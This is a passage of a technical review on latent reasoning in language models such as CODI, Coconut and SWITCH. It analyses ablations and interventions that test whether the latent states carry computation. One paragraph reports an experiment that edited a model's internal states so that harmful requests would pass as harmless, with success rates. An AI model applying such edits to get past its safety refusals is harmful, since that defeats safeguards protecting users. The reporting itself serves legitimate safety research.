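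The guarantee covers only the first token of the answer. Suppose the answer is 1250 and the model writes it as two tokens, "12" and "50". It predicts "50" at the position of "12", where it can attend to everything earlier. A perfect match at every layer would give the two runs the same keys and values at the colon. But the student's cache would still hold latent states where the teacher's holds written steps, and the loss never compares the activations at the words "The answer is". The student could therefore predict "12" correctly and still miss "50".

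This limit matters in practice when answers are negative. If an answer begins with a minus sign, the hidden state at the colon only has to predict that sign and may encode little about the digits. Shen and colleagues found that removing examples with negative answers from the training data improved performance. Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) removed about 1,600 such examples for the same reason when they retrained CODI in *Learning When to Stop*.

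A match at the colon doesn't rule out a bypass either, since the student could compute the teacher's activations directly from the question.

### Results on GSM8K

Shen and colleagues trained both models on about 385,000 GSM8K-style problems with solutions reduced to bare equations. They took the Coconut figure for GPT-2 from Hao and colleagues and gave none for LLaMA-3.2-1B, because Coconut's code was not public.

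| Training | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 44.1% | 61.6% |
| CODI | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | not reported |
| No reasoning | 19.1% | 30.9% |

The test set has 1,319 problems, so sampling error alone is about 1.4 percentage points. CODI's 0.4-point deficit on GPT-2, roughly five problems, is effectively a tie. Its 6-point deficit on LLaMA-3.2-1B is too large to dismiss as sampling error, and in their published abstract Shen and colleagues claim parity only at GPT-2 scale. On GPT-2, CODI was about 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning, and 5.9 times as fast when the written solutions were full sentences.

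A replication, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), found much the same pattern. On GPT-2, CODI scored 42.2%, Coconut 33.1% and written reasoning 41.6%. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, CODI scored 56.0%, written reasoning 59.4% and Coconut 35.7%, with Coconut about ten points below an earlier published result. On ProsQA with GPT-2, however, the replication's Coconut model outperformed its CODI model, 98.0% to 81.6%. The reason is unclear. GPT-2 being poor at writing out these solutions can't fully explain the gap, because CODI's teacher reads correct ones.

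Later methods have outperformed both Coconut (2024) and CODI (2025) on GSM8K. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that, with a 3-billion-parameter model and solutions in full sentences, CODI scores 55.9% and written reasoning scores 68.4%. The paper's own method, LOTUS, came within 1.5 points of written reasoning at that size when the solutions were equations. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), CODI reaches 94% of the accuracy of written reasoning at twice the speed, and the paper's newer method reaches 97% at 3.9 times the speed.

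No term in CODI's loss specifies what the latent states should contain, but intermediate results can often be decoded from them. Shen and colleagues multiplied each state by the vocabulary embeddings and looked at the five highest-scoring tokens. Among problems that CODI answered correctly, the decoded results matched the reference solution 97.1% of the time for problems with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. They then trained GPT-2 to write out only such intermediate results before answering, and it scored 34.0%, well below CODI. They conclude that CODI learns something richer than the decoded numbers. This may be true, but part of the difference in scores could also come from computation outside the latent states.

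### What the ablations show about the target

Shen and colleagues removed or changed one part of CODI at a time, using GPT-2 on GSM8K.

| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.7% |
| Without the L1 loss | 24.5% |
| Teacher also reads the last written step | 31.7% |
| Separate teacher, trained beforehand and frozen | 27.1% |
| Same frozen teacher, student also learns written reasoning | 42.2% |
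| Separate teacher trained alongside, student also learns written reasoning | 42.7% |

Without the L1 loss, the network still learned to reason in writing, and the student still had six latent states and a loss on the answer. But the student's accuracy was only 5.4 points above that of a model with no reasoning. Shen and colleagues say the network treated written and latent reasoning as unrelated tasks. This agrees with the poor result for Coconut without its early stages, where the latent states also had to develop from the answer alone. The colon's activations are a far more detailed signal, with 768 numbers at each of GPT-2's 12 layers. The ablation doesn't show that matching features is better than matching outputs, because it removed the link to the teacher without replacing it. A KL divergence at the colon might not have added much, because a teacher that has just read the correct steps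 will usually give the right first token a high probability, and the student already trains on that token.

CODI normally deletes the last written step from the teacher's text. In Mia's case, the teacher reads "4 × 3 = 12" and must do the subtraction at the answer prompt, so its activations there reflect the use of the 12. If it also reads "20 − 12 = 8", it can copy the 8. The target then mostly reflects copying, which is little help to a student with no written 8 to copy, and accuracy falls by 12 points. Both versions of the teacher would usually predict "8" at the colon, but they would arrive at it differently. The value of a small distance to the target therefore depends on the computation that produced the target, which we can't assess from the teacher's accuracy.

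The teacher and student do not seem to need shared weights. Accuracy was 27.1% with a frozen teacher, but it recovered to 42.2% once the student also practised written reasoning. The student had mainly lacked the ability to reason in text, and without it apparently could not produce activations like the teacher's. Shen and colleagues also credit the shared network with providing a gradual warm-up and compatible representations, but the differences between 42.2%, 42.7% and 43.7% are within sampling error.

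Ning and colleagues tried other targets on LLaMA-3.2-1B. One replaced the colon's activations with an average over all the reasoning tokens, and trained the mean of the student's latent states to match the mean of the teacher's written ones. This gave 42.6% accuracy, compared with 49.7% for their model with CODI's usual target, which they trained on only 85% of the data. Averaging over the whole solution loses the order of the steps, and the model doesn't have to compute its answer through that average as it does through the colon's state. Adding this loss to CODI's also gave lower accuracy than CODI's alone, as did restricting the comparison to the middle 10 of the model's 16 layers. They also report that CODI's training runs often diverged and had to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

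### Aligning hidden states and logits in reinforcement learning

CODI's ablations don't show what an output loss at the same position would have done. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made that kind of substitution in a different setting in *Right Makes Might*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem, and a checker rewarded the correct ones. Wang and colleagues added a small loss that raised the cosine similarity between the correct solutions' last-layer hidden states at the token just before the marker that introduces the final answer. In another run, they applied the same loss to the logits, which are these hidden states multiplied by the output matrix.

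| Added loss | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.12 | 40.31 | 58.75 | 19.79 | 41.74 |
| Logits | 46.67 | 45.42 | 58.54 | 19.90 | 42.63 |
| Hidden states | 59.17 | 50.31 | 62.15 | 27.08 | 49.68 |

The columns show percent accuracy on four competitions. Aligning hidden states raised the average by 8 points, and aligning logits raised it by less than 1. Wang and colleagues say that logit alignment brought no improvement, which is fair for three of the competitions, but accuracy on AIME 2026 rose by 5 points.

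Matching logits worked less well than matching hidden states in this experiment, even though only one matrix multiplication separates them, so comparing models closer to their outputs is not always better. One likely reason is the position at which the models were compared. The next token there is the start of the answer marker, which is the same for every correct solution, so the model's prediction contains almost no information about the answer. The hidden state, however, can already contain information that later tokens will use. At CODI's colon, by contrast, the next token is the answer itself.

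The comparison also favors hidden-state alignment, because Wang and colleagues chose the weight of the added loss by testing several values on hidden states, then used the same weight for the logits. This weight strongly affects the result. At half the chosen value, hidden-state alignment averaged 43.76, about 1 point above the logit result. Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of agreement between predictions. It counts unlikely tokens as much as likely ones, and it changes when we add a constant to every logit, even though the probabilities stay the same. KL divergence would have been a better test of output matching.

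This evidence bears only indirectly on latent reasoning, because the model wrote its reasoning out in full and so had no latent states to train or removed steps to replace. The loss also pulled correct attempts towards one another rather than towards a teacher's solution. The reward continued to train the model's answers throughout, just as CODI keeps a loss on the student's answer, so neither experiment shows that feature matching works on its own.

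## What interventions show about Coconut and CODI

Coconut's and CODI's latent states resemble the hidden states of written steps in some respects, and researchers can often decode intermediate results from them. Neither fact shows that the model uses the latent states to produce its answer. To test that, researchers remove, replace or edit the states and check whether the answer changes. These interventions usually have little effect on logic puzzles and more on arithmetic, but the effect also depends on model size and answer format.

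### Resemblance to written steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make the strongest claims that latent states resemble written reasoning. They trained Coconut and CODI models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 GSM8K problems with correct written solutions. For each written step, they compared the final-layer hidden state at the end of the step with the average of the latent states that roughly corresponded to that step.

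Their first measure was linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of a matrix Z be the latent vector for one problem, and each row of C the hidden state of the matching written step, with the mean of every column subtracted. Then

CKA(Z, C) = ‖ZᵀC‖² / (‖ZᵀZ‖ ‖CᵀC‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It is high when problems with similar latent states also have similar written-step states, and it doesn't change if we rotate, reflect or uniformly rescale either set of vectors. A high score therefore can't tell us how a fixed reader would respond. In the toy example, reversing the sign of every latent state's second coordinate flips all the predictions, yet the CKA between the old and new states is exactly 1.

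Chang and colleagues describe their CKA scores as strong but give no baseline. They need one because they used batches of 64 steps, and CKA is biased upwards when there are far fewer examples than dimensions. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and for 64 pairs of unrelated random vectors of that length with independent entries, the expected score is about 0.98. The bias is smaller for real hidden states, which vary mostly along a limited number of directions, but measuring how much smaller would require comparing hidden states from mismatched problems.

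They also trained a linear map to convert each latent state into the hidden state of its written step, which raised the cosine similarity by 0.61. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the latent states scored at most 0.39 before conversion, so they were not close to their targets. The gain may overstate what the latent states contain. Hidden states often have a large component in common, so a map that always produced the average hidden state of the written steps could score well without using anything specific to the problem. When they passed the latent states through the model's output layer, the top token was correct 38% of the time, better than chance.

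Chang and colleagues then intervened on the latent states and measured how often the answer changed.

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent states | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Swap in another problem's latent states | 2.5% |
| Swap in another problem's written reasoning | 95.0% |
| Move an early latent state one gradient step towards the correct answer | 24.1% |

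They conclude that the latent states encode transferable reasoning, but the answer stayed the same in 97.5% of the swaps, so it hardly depended on which problem the latent states came from. Their case for transfer rests on a separate directional score, which was 48.3% for latent states and 30.0% for text. If this score is the share of swaps that moved the output towards the donor problem's answer, 48.3% is about what we would expect by chance. However, the gradient edit shows that the reader can respond when a latent state changes in the right direction.

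Another experiment moved latent states partway towards their mapped written-step states. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points across three models and both training methods. Each gain is about the size of the sampling error, but accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons on three maths tests, so closer resemblance may help a little.

### Removing the latent states

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended latent reasoning early in models based on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models normally used six latent states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end-of-latent token after zero to five states and checked how many the model needed before its answer settled on the one it gave after all six. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models rarely needed any latent states. Models trained to reason in text needed 47% to 98% of their written reasoning. On GSM8K, every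 latent model needed some of its latent states, but a smaller share than the text models needed of their written steps.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same on ProsQA with GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2. They removed Coconut's latent states and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Predictions changed by at most 1.0%.

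In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal and colleagues ran the test on both kinds of task with GPT-2. The pause-token model went through Coconut's training stages with learned tokens instead of fed-back hidden states. The mixed-stage model is Coconut trained sometimes on examples from other stages.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, latents removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
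| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut lost over three-quarters of its accuracy on arithmetic and almost none on the puzzles. The mixed-stage model did better on arithmetic without its latent states, probably because it had also trained on examples with fully written solutions and so went back to reasoning in text.

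These results show that a trained model depends on its latent states for arithmetic, but it might have become as accurate without them. Coconut was never trained to answer arithmetic problems directly, which may be the only reason it does badly without latent states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by training each network to answer in three ways: directly, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. On the logic tasks, Coconut's latent mode was no better than its direct mode, and CODI's was within 0.4 points. On GSM8K, latent reasoning beat direct answers by 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2, but in the other three combinations of method and base model the two modes differed by at most 2.4 points.

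Training in three modes at once could have made latent reasoning worse, and results differ between experiments. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test of CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, latent reasoning scored 2.4 points below direct answers. They cite an earlier test by Cywiński and colleagues in which it scored 4.9 points above. When Shen and colleagues trained separate models for latent reasoning and direct answers, the advantage was 24.7 points. Much of CODI's improvement over direct answers thus seems to come from training on worked solutions rather than from the extra computation in the latent states.

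The early-stopping results also suggest that Coconut settles on an answer early on ProsQA, instead of exploring several paths in its latent states as Hao and colleagues reported. Hao and colleagues noted that the first latent state gives most of its probability to one category, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that this category is the model's final answer. They add that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found parallel search in models trained from scratch to use latent states, but not in fine-tuned ones. This would explain why the small transformer in *Reasoning by Superposition* behaved differently.

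### Replacing the latent states

Some experiments swap in latent states from other problems to test whether the states' content matters, which removing them can't show. Zhang, Tang and colleagues did this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, using four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU. Swapping written reasoning between questions changed 53% to 75% of answers and lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points. Swapping Coconut's latent states changed 8% to 23% of answers and shifted accuracy by at most 3.4 points. The latent states therefore had some influence on answers, but it helped about as often as it hurt.

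Zhang and colleagues also edited the models' internal states so that a harmful request would look harmless and the model would comply. In two Llama models, editing the written reasoning worked in 50% and 58% of cases, while editing the latent states worked in 5% and 0%. In Qwen 2.5 7B the difference was small, at 11.9% for written reasoning and 9.6% for latent states.

Both experiments used models trained for latent reasoning on ProntoQA, where latent states are unnecessary, and tested them on other kinds of questions. They show that Coconut training on one task doesn't make latent states important on another. They provide less evidence about tasks where training requires the latent states.

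Zhang and colleagues also argue that latent reasoning encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut's stages on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and put a passage related to the correct answer before each question. The model's accuracy was near 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when it pointed to a wrong one. After the first epoch, when the model still reasoned in text, the misleading passage accounted for about 20% of errors. From the second epoch, when training introduced latent states, it accounted for nearly all of them. But the second epoch also gave the model more training on the biased data. Without a comparison model that reasoned in text throughout, we can't tell how much of the change the latent states caused.

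Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, made two versions of GSM8K, one with open-ended answers and one with two answer choices, and trained a separate GPT-2 Coconut model on each. At various points in training, they replaced all the latent states with random noise of the same length.

| Task | Answers changed, first test | Answers changed, last test |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (two choices) | 13.9% | 0.0% |
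| GSM8K, two choices | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| GSM8K, open-ended | 64.1% | 87.4% |

Swapping in latent states from other questions produced the same trend. By the end of training, swaps changed 93% of open-ended answers but only 11% of two-choice answers. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a small disturbance can change an open-ended number more easily than a choice between two letters, but they moved in opposite directions during training. Answer format therefore explains part of the difference between arithmetic and logic.

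The two-choice model probably learned to pick the right option without working out the answer. The open-ended model solved 35.6% of the validation problems. A model that solved that many and guessed the rest would score about 68% with two choices, but the two-choice model scored 86.8%. It also outperformed a model that reasoned in text, which scored 82.8%, while depending less and less on its latent states.

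### Responding to a changed problem

A student can also be highly accurate yet fail the strongest version of the functional criterion, which requires it to respond to changes as the teacher does. Jin and colleagues edited one sentence in each of 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the correct answer switched to the other candidate, and checked each edit with a search program. They then measured how often a model that had solved the original puzzle also switched its answer.

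On GPT-2, the model that reasoned in text switched answers 72.5% of the time, Coconut 16.6%, CODI 3.8% and a model with no reasoning 0.3%. Coconut was still the most accurate of the four on the original puzzles, and edited text alone didn't generally confuse it. Late in training, it answered 96.8% of puzzles correctly after an edit that left the answer the same, but 20.9% after one that changed it. Guessing between the two candidates would give about 50%, so Coconut was usually keeping its old answer.

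Coconut had been more responsive earlier in training. As it trained with two latent states and then three, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of solved puzzles on which it switched correctly fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. That share fell most sharply in the first epoch after the third written step disappeared, which left the shortest puzzles with no written reasoning. When Jin and colleagues delayed this change by six epochs, the drop came six epochs later, so removing the written step seems to have caused it. CODI, which has no such stages, was unresponsive from the start. But Jin and colleagues had to adapt CODI to ProsQA themselves, and they did not check their version on its original benchmarks.

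Part of the problem seems to be that Coconut's loss has no target for each latent state. Jin and colleagues added one, training each state to predict the first token of the category that the missing step reached. By the end of training, the share of correct switches had risen from 10% to 30%, and accuracy from 90% to 96%. A loss at the latent states can therefore make a model behave more like one that reasons in text, though this model remained far less responsive than the text model. The experiment doesn't show that the improvement came through the latent states' content, because the extra loss also changed the rest of the network.

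Seddik and Fard's audit covered four properties of a good latent thought: causality, minimality, separability and stability. It also distinguished between methods of similar accuracy.

### Which part of the cache carries the computation

A swap that changes the answer may have transferred an intermediate result or a finished answer, or it may only have disturbed the model. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) introduces a test to distinguish these possibilities. In one of its problems, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls. The test copies part of the key-value cache from a second problem, in which 11 red balls remain, into the first run. If that part carries the number of red balls, the first run should now produce 11 + 8 = 19.

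Because this answer is known in advance, the researchers can distinguish a successful transfer from damage. Some controls copy only the keys, only the values or only the current hidden state. Others use source problems that share the answer or one of the quantities but not the whole computation. Ding and colleagues also test whether the original computation needs a part of the cache by overwriting that part with the same part from a random problem of the same type. They interpret the results only if the unaltered model answers at least 80% of problems correctly.

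In Ding and colleagues' main CODI model, based on GPT-2, the values at the latent positions carried the computation. Copying the values from layers 8 and 9 alone made the predicted answer the most likely of four candidates in 88% to 91% of cases, while the controls had much weaker effects. Copying the cache from a single latent position worked in 20% of cases, but copying three or more worked in at least 98%. Overwriting the late-layer values with those from a random problem left the original answer the most likely in only 21% of cases. This is strong evidence that the reader used the content of the latent states. That content was spread across several positions, so comparing one latent state with one written step could easily miss it.

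The result did not hold for CODI in general. In three newly trained, high-accuracy models, copying the same values worked in only 5% to 14% of cases. Copying the entire cache still worked in about 87% to 91%, but neither the question's part nor the latent part was enough on its own. Results were clearer in several 8-billion-parameter models, where copying the question's cache almost always produced the predicted answer on arithmetic and several other tasks, while copying the latent part never did. The question's cache was already sufficient before latent reasoning began.

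This agrees with Chang and colleagues' swaps, which changed 2.5% of answers and were also done in larger models. A larger model can do more of the computation while processing the question, which makes it more likely to bypass the latent states. But the models also differed in training and sometimes in task, so size may not be the only reason.

### Influence in a few directions

The experiments so far suggest that models use latent states to varying degrees. Aswal and colleagues measured this influence by causal tracing. They ran a model on one problem, then on a second with a different answer, and copied some of the first run's activations into the second run. The score is the share of the KL divergence between the two runs' predictions that this removes, so a score of 1 means that the first run's predictions are fully restored.

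On ProsQA, restoring the latent positions had no effect, while restoring the question recovered most of the original predictions. On GSM8K, restoring one latent position at a time helped a little, and restoring all at once gave the strongest recovery in both Coconut and CODI. No single latent state seems to hold the whole computation, as Ding and colleagues also found in their main CODI model.

Aswal and colleagues then looked for the directions within a latent state to which the loss was most sensitive, and found that the state's influence was often concentrated in a few of them. Similarly, the toy reader responds to only one of three coordinates. This concentration may also explain why Chang and colleagues changed 24% of answers with a small gradient edit but only 2.5% by swapping whole latent states. The gradient edit follows a direction that affects the answer, while two problems' latent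 states may differ mainly in directions that have little effect. CKA, like squared error, doesn't account for how strongly each direction affects the output, so a latent state can have a high CKA score whether its influence is strong or weak. Latent states with little influence also tended to stay nearly the same from one step to the next, while influential ones changed in a more structured way.

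### What the latent states contain

On arithmetic problems, the latent states contain much of the expected solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten most likely tokens at each latent position and searched backwards from the answer for a complete reference solution. In Mia's problem, the search would start at 8, then look for the 20 and 12 that produce it, then for the 4 and 3 that produce the 12.

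For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the reference solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. For Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B and both CODI models, the search succeeded in 65% to 71% of cases with the question's numbers and 8% to 17% without them, because the latent states mostly contained results rather than the numbers used to compute them. When the model's answer was wrong, the search found a valid solution in 24% to 36% of cases. Control searches for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps matched only 2% to 8% of the time, even when the best of five was counted, so the search's success was not just a result of looking at many tokens.

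They also tested whether the decoded numbers followed changes in the question. If Mia buys 5 notebooks instead of 4, the number decoded from the latent state that holds the result of the multiplication should change from 12 to 15. Using three such edits per step, they verified a complete solution in 67% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, or 93% if one successful edit per step was enough. This test used 460 problems with numbers that were easy to decode. It shows that the latent states track the computation, but the numbers could change this way even if the reader never used them.

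Intermediate results can also be decoded from models without latent reasoning. Aswal and colleagues decoded correct intermediate results more often from the pause-token model than from CODI, although the pause-token model does not feed hidden states back as inputs and was much less accurate on arithmetic. In every model they tested, the decoded results followed the order of the written steps less and less in later latent states.

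Combining decoding with intervention gives better evidence. Cywiński and colleagues, whose work Dilgren and Wiegreffe extended, studied CODI on Llama-3.2-1B with three-step arithmetic problems. They found that the third and fifth latent states held the first two intermediate results. Altering the model's activations confirmed that it needed these results to answer correctly.

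## What zeroing and swapping a latent state can prove

The effect of replacing a latent state depends partly on what replaces it. In two experiments from 2026, zeroing the latent states made a model's answers much worse, while replacing them with random vectors did little harm, yet the researchers drew opposite conclusions. In a third experiment, swapping latent states between problems barely changed the scores but changed most of the written answers.

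### Zeros, random vectors and swaps

Zeroing a latent state removes its content, but it also gives the model an input unlike any in its training. In a transformer without bias terms, such as the Qwen3 models in the first two experiments, a zero vector produces a zero query in the first layer. Every earlier position then gets the same attention score, so the layer takes a plain average of everything before it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions push a network's internal vectors outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers don't respond to them, but others activate pathways that are dormant in normal use. A wrong answer after zeroing may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

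Replacing a state with a random vector of the same length preserves its length but removes its information about the problem. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that particular vector. If the answer changes, the cause could be either the lost content or the unfamiliar direction. Wei and colleagues therefore count random vectors and deletion as tests of the interface, and use constant vectors and swaps to test content. A swapped state has the wrong content but is otherwise a normal input.

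In all three experiments, the researchers replaced the vector that enters the model at a latent position. The model's layers can still attend to the problem from that position, so the keys and values stored there may again contain problem-specific information. Swapping the cached keys and values, as Ding and colleagues did with CODI, gives the model less opportunity to restore this information.

### SWITCH and the choice of solved problems

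*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWITCH, a system based on Qwen3-8B that alternates between text and latent reasoning. When the model writes a special boundary token, it starts feeding its last hidden state back as input, as Coconut does. After at least four such steps, it can write a second boundary token and return to text. Yang and colleagues first trained the model in stages adapted from Coconut's, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The best version solved 79.3% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while a model trained to reason entirely in text solved 80.6%.

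They then changed the vectors fed in at every latent position, or skipped the latent steps. They report accuracy on all the problems tested and on the subset the unaltered model had solved using latent steps.

| Change | All problems | Solved with latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | 72% | 90.5% |
| Latent steps skipped | 70% | 81.0% |
| Zero vector | 42% | 33.3% |

The unaltered model's accuracy on the solved problems was 100% by definition. Yang and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the specific hidden state the model feeds back. They argue that the latent steps can't be redundant, because skipping them lowers accuracy by 19.0 points, and that zeroing the hidden state destroys the transition that carries the reasoning.

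The results with random vectors are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. If the answer depended on the specific hidden state, a random vector should do about as much damage as a zero vector, since neither contains that state. Yang and colleagues suggest that a random vector of the same length preserves "local geometry", but in 4,096 dimensions such a vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the original, so it preserves little besides length.

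Selecting solved problems also exaggerates the smaller losses. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems, and an intervention turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Overall accuracy is still 70%, but accuracy on the 70 problems solved at first falls from 100% to 86%, because those answers could only change from right to wrong. Something like this may have happened when Yang and colleagues skipped the latent steps. Across all problems, 26% of the answers changed, but accuracy was 70%, close to the 72.6% that the model from this training run normally scored on MATH-500. Selecting problems on which the model used latent steps, whether or not it solved them, would have avoided the bias.

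The number of solved problems may also have been small. Yang and colleagues don't state it, but their percentages fit 7, 17 and 19 correct answers out of 21, or multiples of these. If there were only 21 problems, the difference between skipping the latent steps and using random vectors was two correct answers.

The effect of zeroing, which also lowered accuracy on all problems to 42%, is hard to explain by selection or a small sample. It is strong evidence that a zero vector disrupts the model, but weak evidence that the original vector held a step of the solution, especially because the model could do so much of its work in text. On problems it solved using latent steps, it ran about seven of them and wrote about 1,200 tokens on average.

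Yang and colleagues have some evidence that latent states carry problem-specific content. On a trigonometry problem, passing the first latent step's hidden state through the output layer produced words such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle". They describe this decoding as qualitative and warn against treating it as a faithful reconstruction of the reasoning. The words could also come from attention to the problem's text rather than from the vector fed back. Yang and colleagues place the useful computation in the first step because the model gave the token for leaving latent mode a probability close to 1 at every latent step.

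### The chess model and its trained weights

The chess experiment covers a wider range of interventions. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to explain a chess position and choose a move, then replaced the first two of five written sections with four latent states. Kshirsagar then applied reinforcement learning, penalizing illegal moves and rewarding legal ones according to their quality. The model was tested on the same 100 positions before and after reinforcement learning, and the second test was repeated on 1,000 positions. The table shows how often the model produced a legal move and how often its output followed the required format.

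| Latent states | Legal, before RL | Legal, after RL | Legal, after RL (1,000 positions) | Correct format (1,000 positions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48% | 58% | 56.7% | 100% |
| One average vector for all boards | 48% | 58% | 56.5% | 100% |
| Random vectors of typical length | 48% | 60% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% | 100% |
| Replaced with padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% | 83.3% |
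| Zeroed | 1% | 9% | 11.3% | 19.0% |

As in SWITCH, zeroing does the most damage, removal does less and random vectors do the least. Kshirsagar nevertheless concludes that the model doesn't rely on the content of its latent states, and that the improvement from reinforcement learning lies in the trained weights.

The interventions suggest that the weight changes from reinforcement learning improve play without making better use of the latent states. Training raised the share of legal moves by 10 points with the normal latent states, by 10 with the same average vector in their place for every board, and by 13 with no latent states.

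The last column of the table also helps explain the collapse under zeroing. Most outputs were no longer in the required format, but 59% of the correctly formatted ones contained a legal move, about the same as normal. Those outputs may have come from easier positions. Still, zeroing seems mainly to have stopped the model from producing a usable answer, rather than removing information it needed to find legal moves. Padding tokens caused a milder version of the same problem. Models normally learn to ignore these tokens, and Kshirsagar forced this one to attend to them.

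Kshirsagar also measured the latent states directly and found that their average cosine similarity across different boards was 0.992, both before and after reinforcement learning. A method for decoding hidden states recovered the next chess piece about 94% of the time from written reasoning, but recovered almost nothing coherent from the latent states. These results are consistent with a model that uses much the same vectors for every board, but high cosine similarity doesn't rule out small differences that matter, as in the toy example. The replacement tests are more direct evidence because they measure the reader's response.

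In another run, Kshirsagar had the model sample a token at each latent step so that reinforcement learning could train the content of those steps. Legal moves rose only from 44% to 50%. This might mean that better content doesn't help, or just that this training method works poorly.

Kshirsagar's claim that reinforcement learning made the model more robust is less well supported. With zeroed states, the model kept 2% of its legal moves before reinforcement learning and 16% after, but the number of legal moves it lost rose slightly, from 47 to 49.

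The strongest defense of SWITCH is that the chess model may never have learned to do useful computation in its latent states. It matched the best move of the chess engine Stockfish in only 9–10% of positions, about the rate Kshirsagar expects from random legal moves. Solving a competition problem may also require intermediate results that choosing a legal move does not. Substituting random vectors lowered SWITCH's score by 9.5 points on the problems it had solved but had no measurable effect on the chess model. Kshirsagar does not explain this difference.

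This reply makes it reasonable not to extend the chess result to SWITCH, but it doesn't show that SWITCH uses problem-specific latent states. The 9.5-point loss was measured on problems selected because the model had solved them, whereas the chess test included every position. Yang and colleagues didn't swap latent states between problems, which would have tested their claim more directly.

### Equal scores with different outputs

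Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, did run swaps. They studied LatentChem, a chemistry model that generates ten latent states and uses them to update its representation of a molecule. They had it describe 200 molecules and do six optimisation tasks, each of which involved modifying 100 molecules to improve a property such as solubility. After the model computed its latent states for a molecule, the researchers replaced them with the states from another molecule in the same task, but kept the original molecule and its updated representation.

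The scores barely changed. On the descriptions, the average METEOR score, which measures word overlap with a reference text, fell from 0.1558 to 0.1535 after the swaps. On the optimisation tasks, the model's scores were 94.5% to 103.3% of the originals.

The outputs were less stable than these averages suggest. In the optimisation tasks, the model produced the same molecule in 87% to 93% of cases, but only 16.5% of the extracted descriptions were identical. A method judged by METEOR alone would seem to have preserved the model's behaviour, although most of the descriptions had changed.

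Two descriptions count as different if a single word changes, and the normal descriptions averaged 123 words, so a changed description may mean the same thing and be just as good. When another language model compared the full responses for chemical accuracy, it rated 67% of the pairs as ties, the swapped version as better in 20% and the original as better in 13%. The latent states affected how the model described a molecule, but having the right molecule's states didn't make the description more accurate.

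Swapping in another molecule's latent states also didn't clearly change the answers' similarity to that molecule on any of the seven tasks. None of the 600 optimisation outputs reproduced the other molecule or the model's original answer for it. Adding random noise a tenth as large as the latent states changed 5% to 12% of the optimised molecules, similar to the 7% to 13% that changed after swaps. Many of the changes after swaps may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to small disturbances rather than transferred chemical information.

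LatentChem's latent states follow almost the same path for every molecule, and a typical swap changed them by only about 8% of their size on the description task and 4% on the others. Larger differences in content might have mattered, so Lu and colleagues trained latent-reasoning models from another chemistry model. In these models, swaps on the description task were about three to four times as large, but the scores changed by less than half a percent.

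Removing LatentChem's latent states had a much larger effect. Its METEOR score fell to 0.0610, mainly because the model moved most of the description into numbered steps and left a final answer of about 17 words, the only part METEOR scored. The total length hardly changed, and the language-model judge found no clear loss of accuracy. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a similar problem with written reasoning, where cutting the reasoning short makes the model seem more dependent on the text's content than it is, because the cut also disrupts the format.

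Lu and colleagues suggest that LatentChem's latent states act like a soft prompt, a set of vectors that steers the model's responses and is the same for every input. Replacing a molecule's latent states with an average of those from 40 other molecules preserved 97% to 102% of LatentChem's scores. Among the newly trained models, those with soft prompts also performed about as well as those with latent reasoning. Despite their similar scores, the two kinds of model gave identical descriptions only 40% to 44% of the time.

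### When the information is available twice

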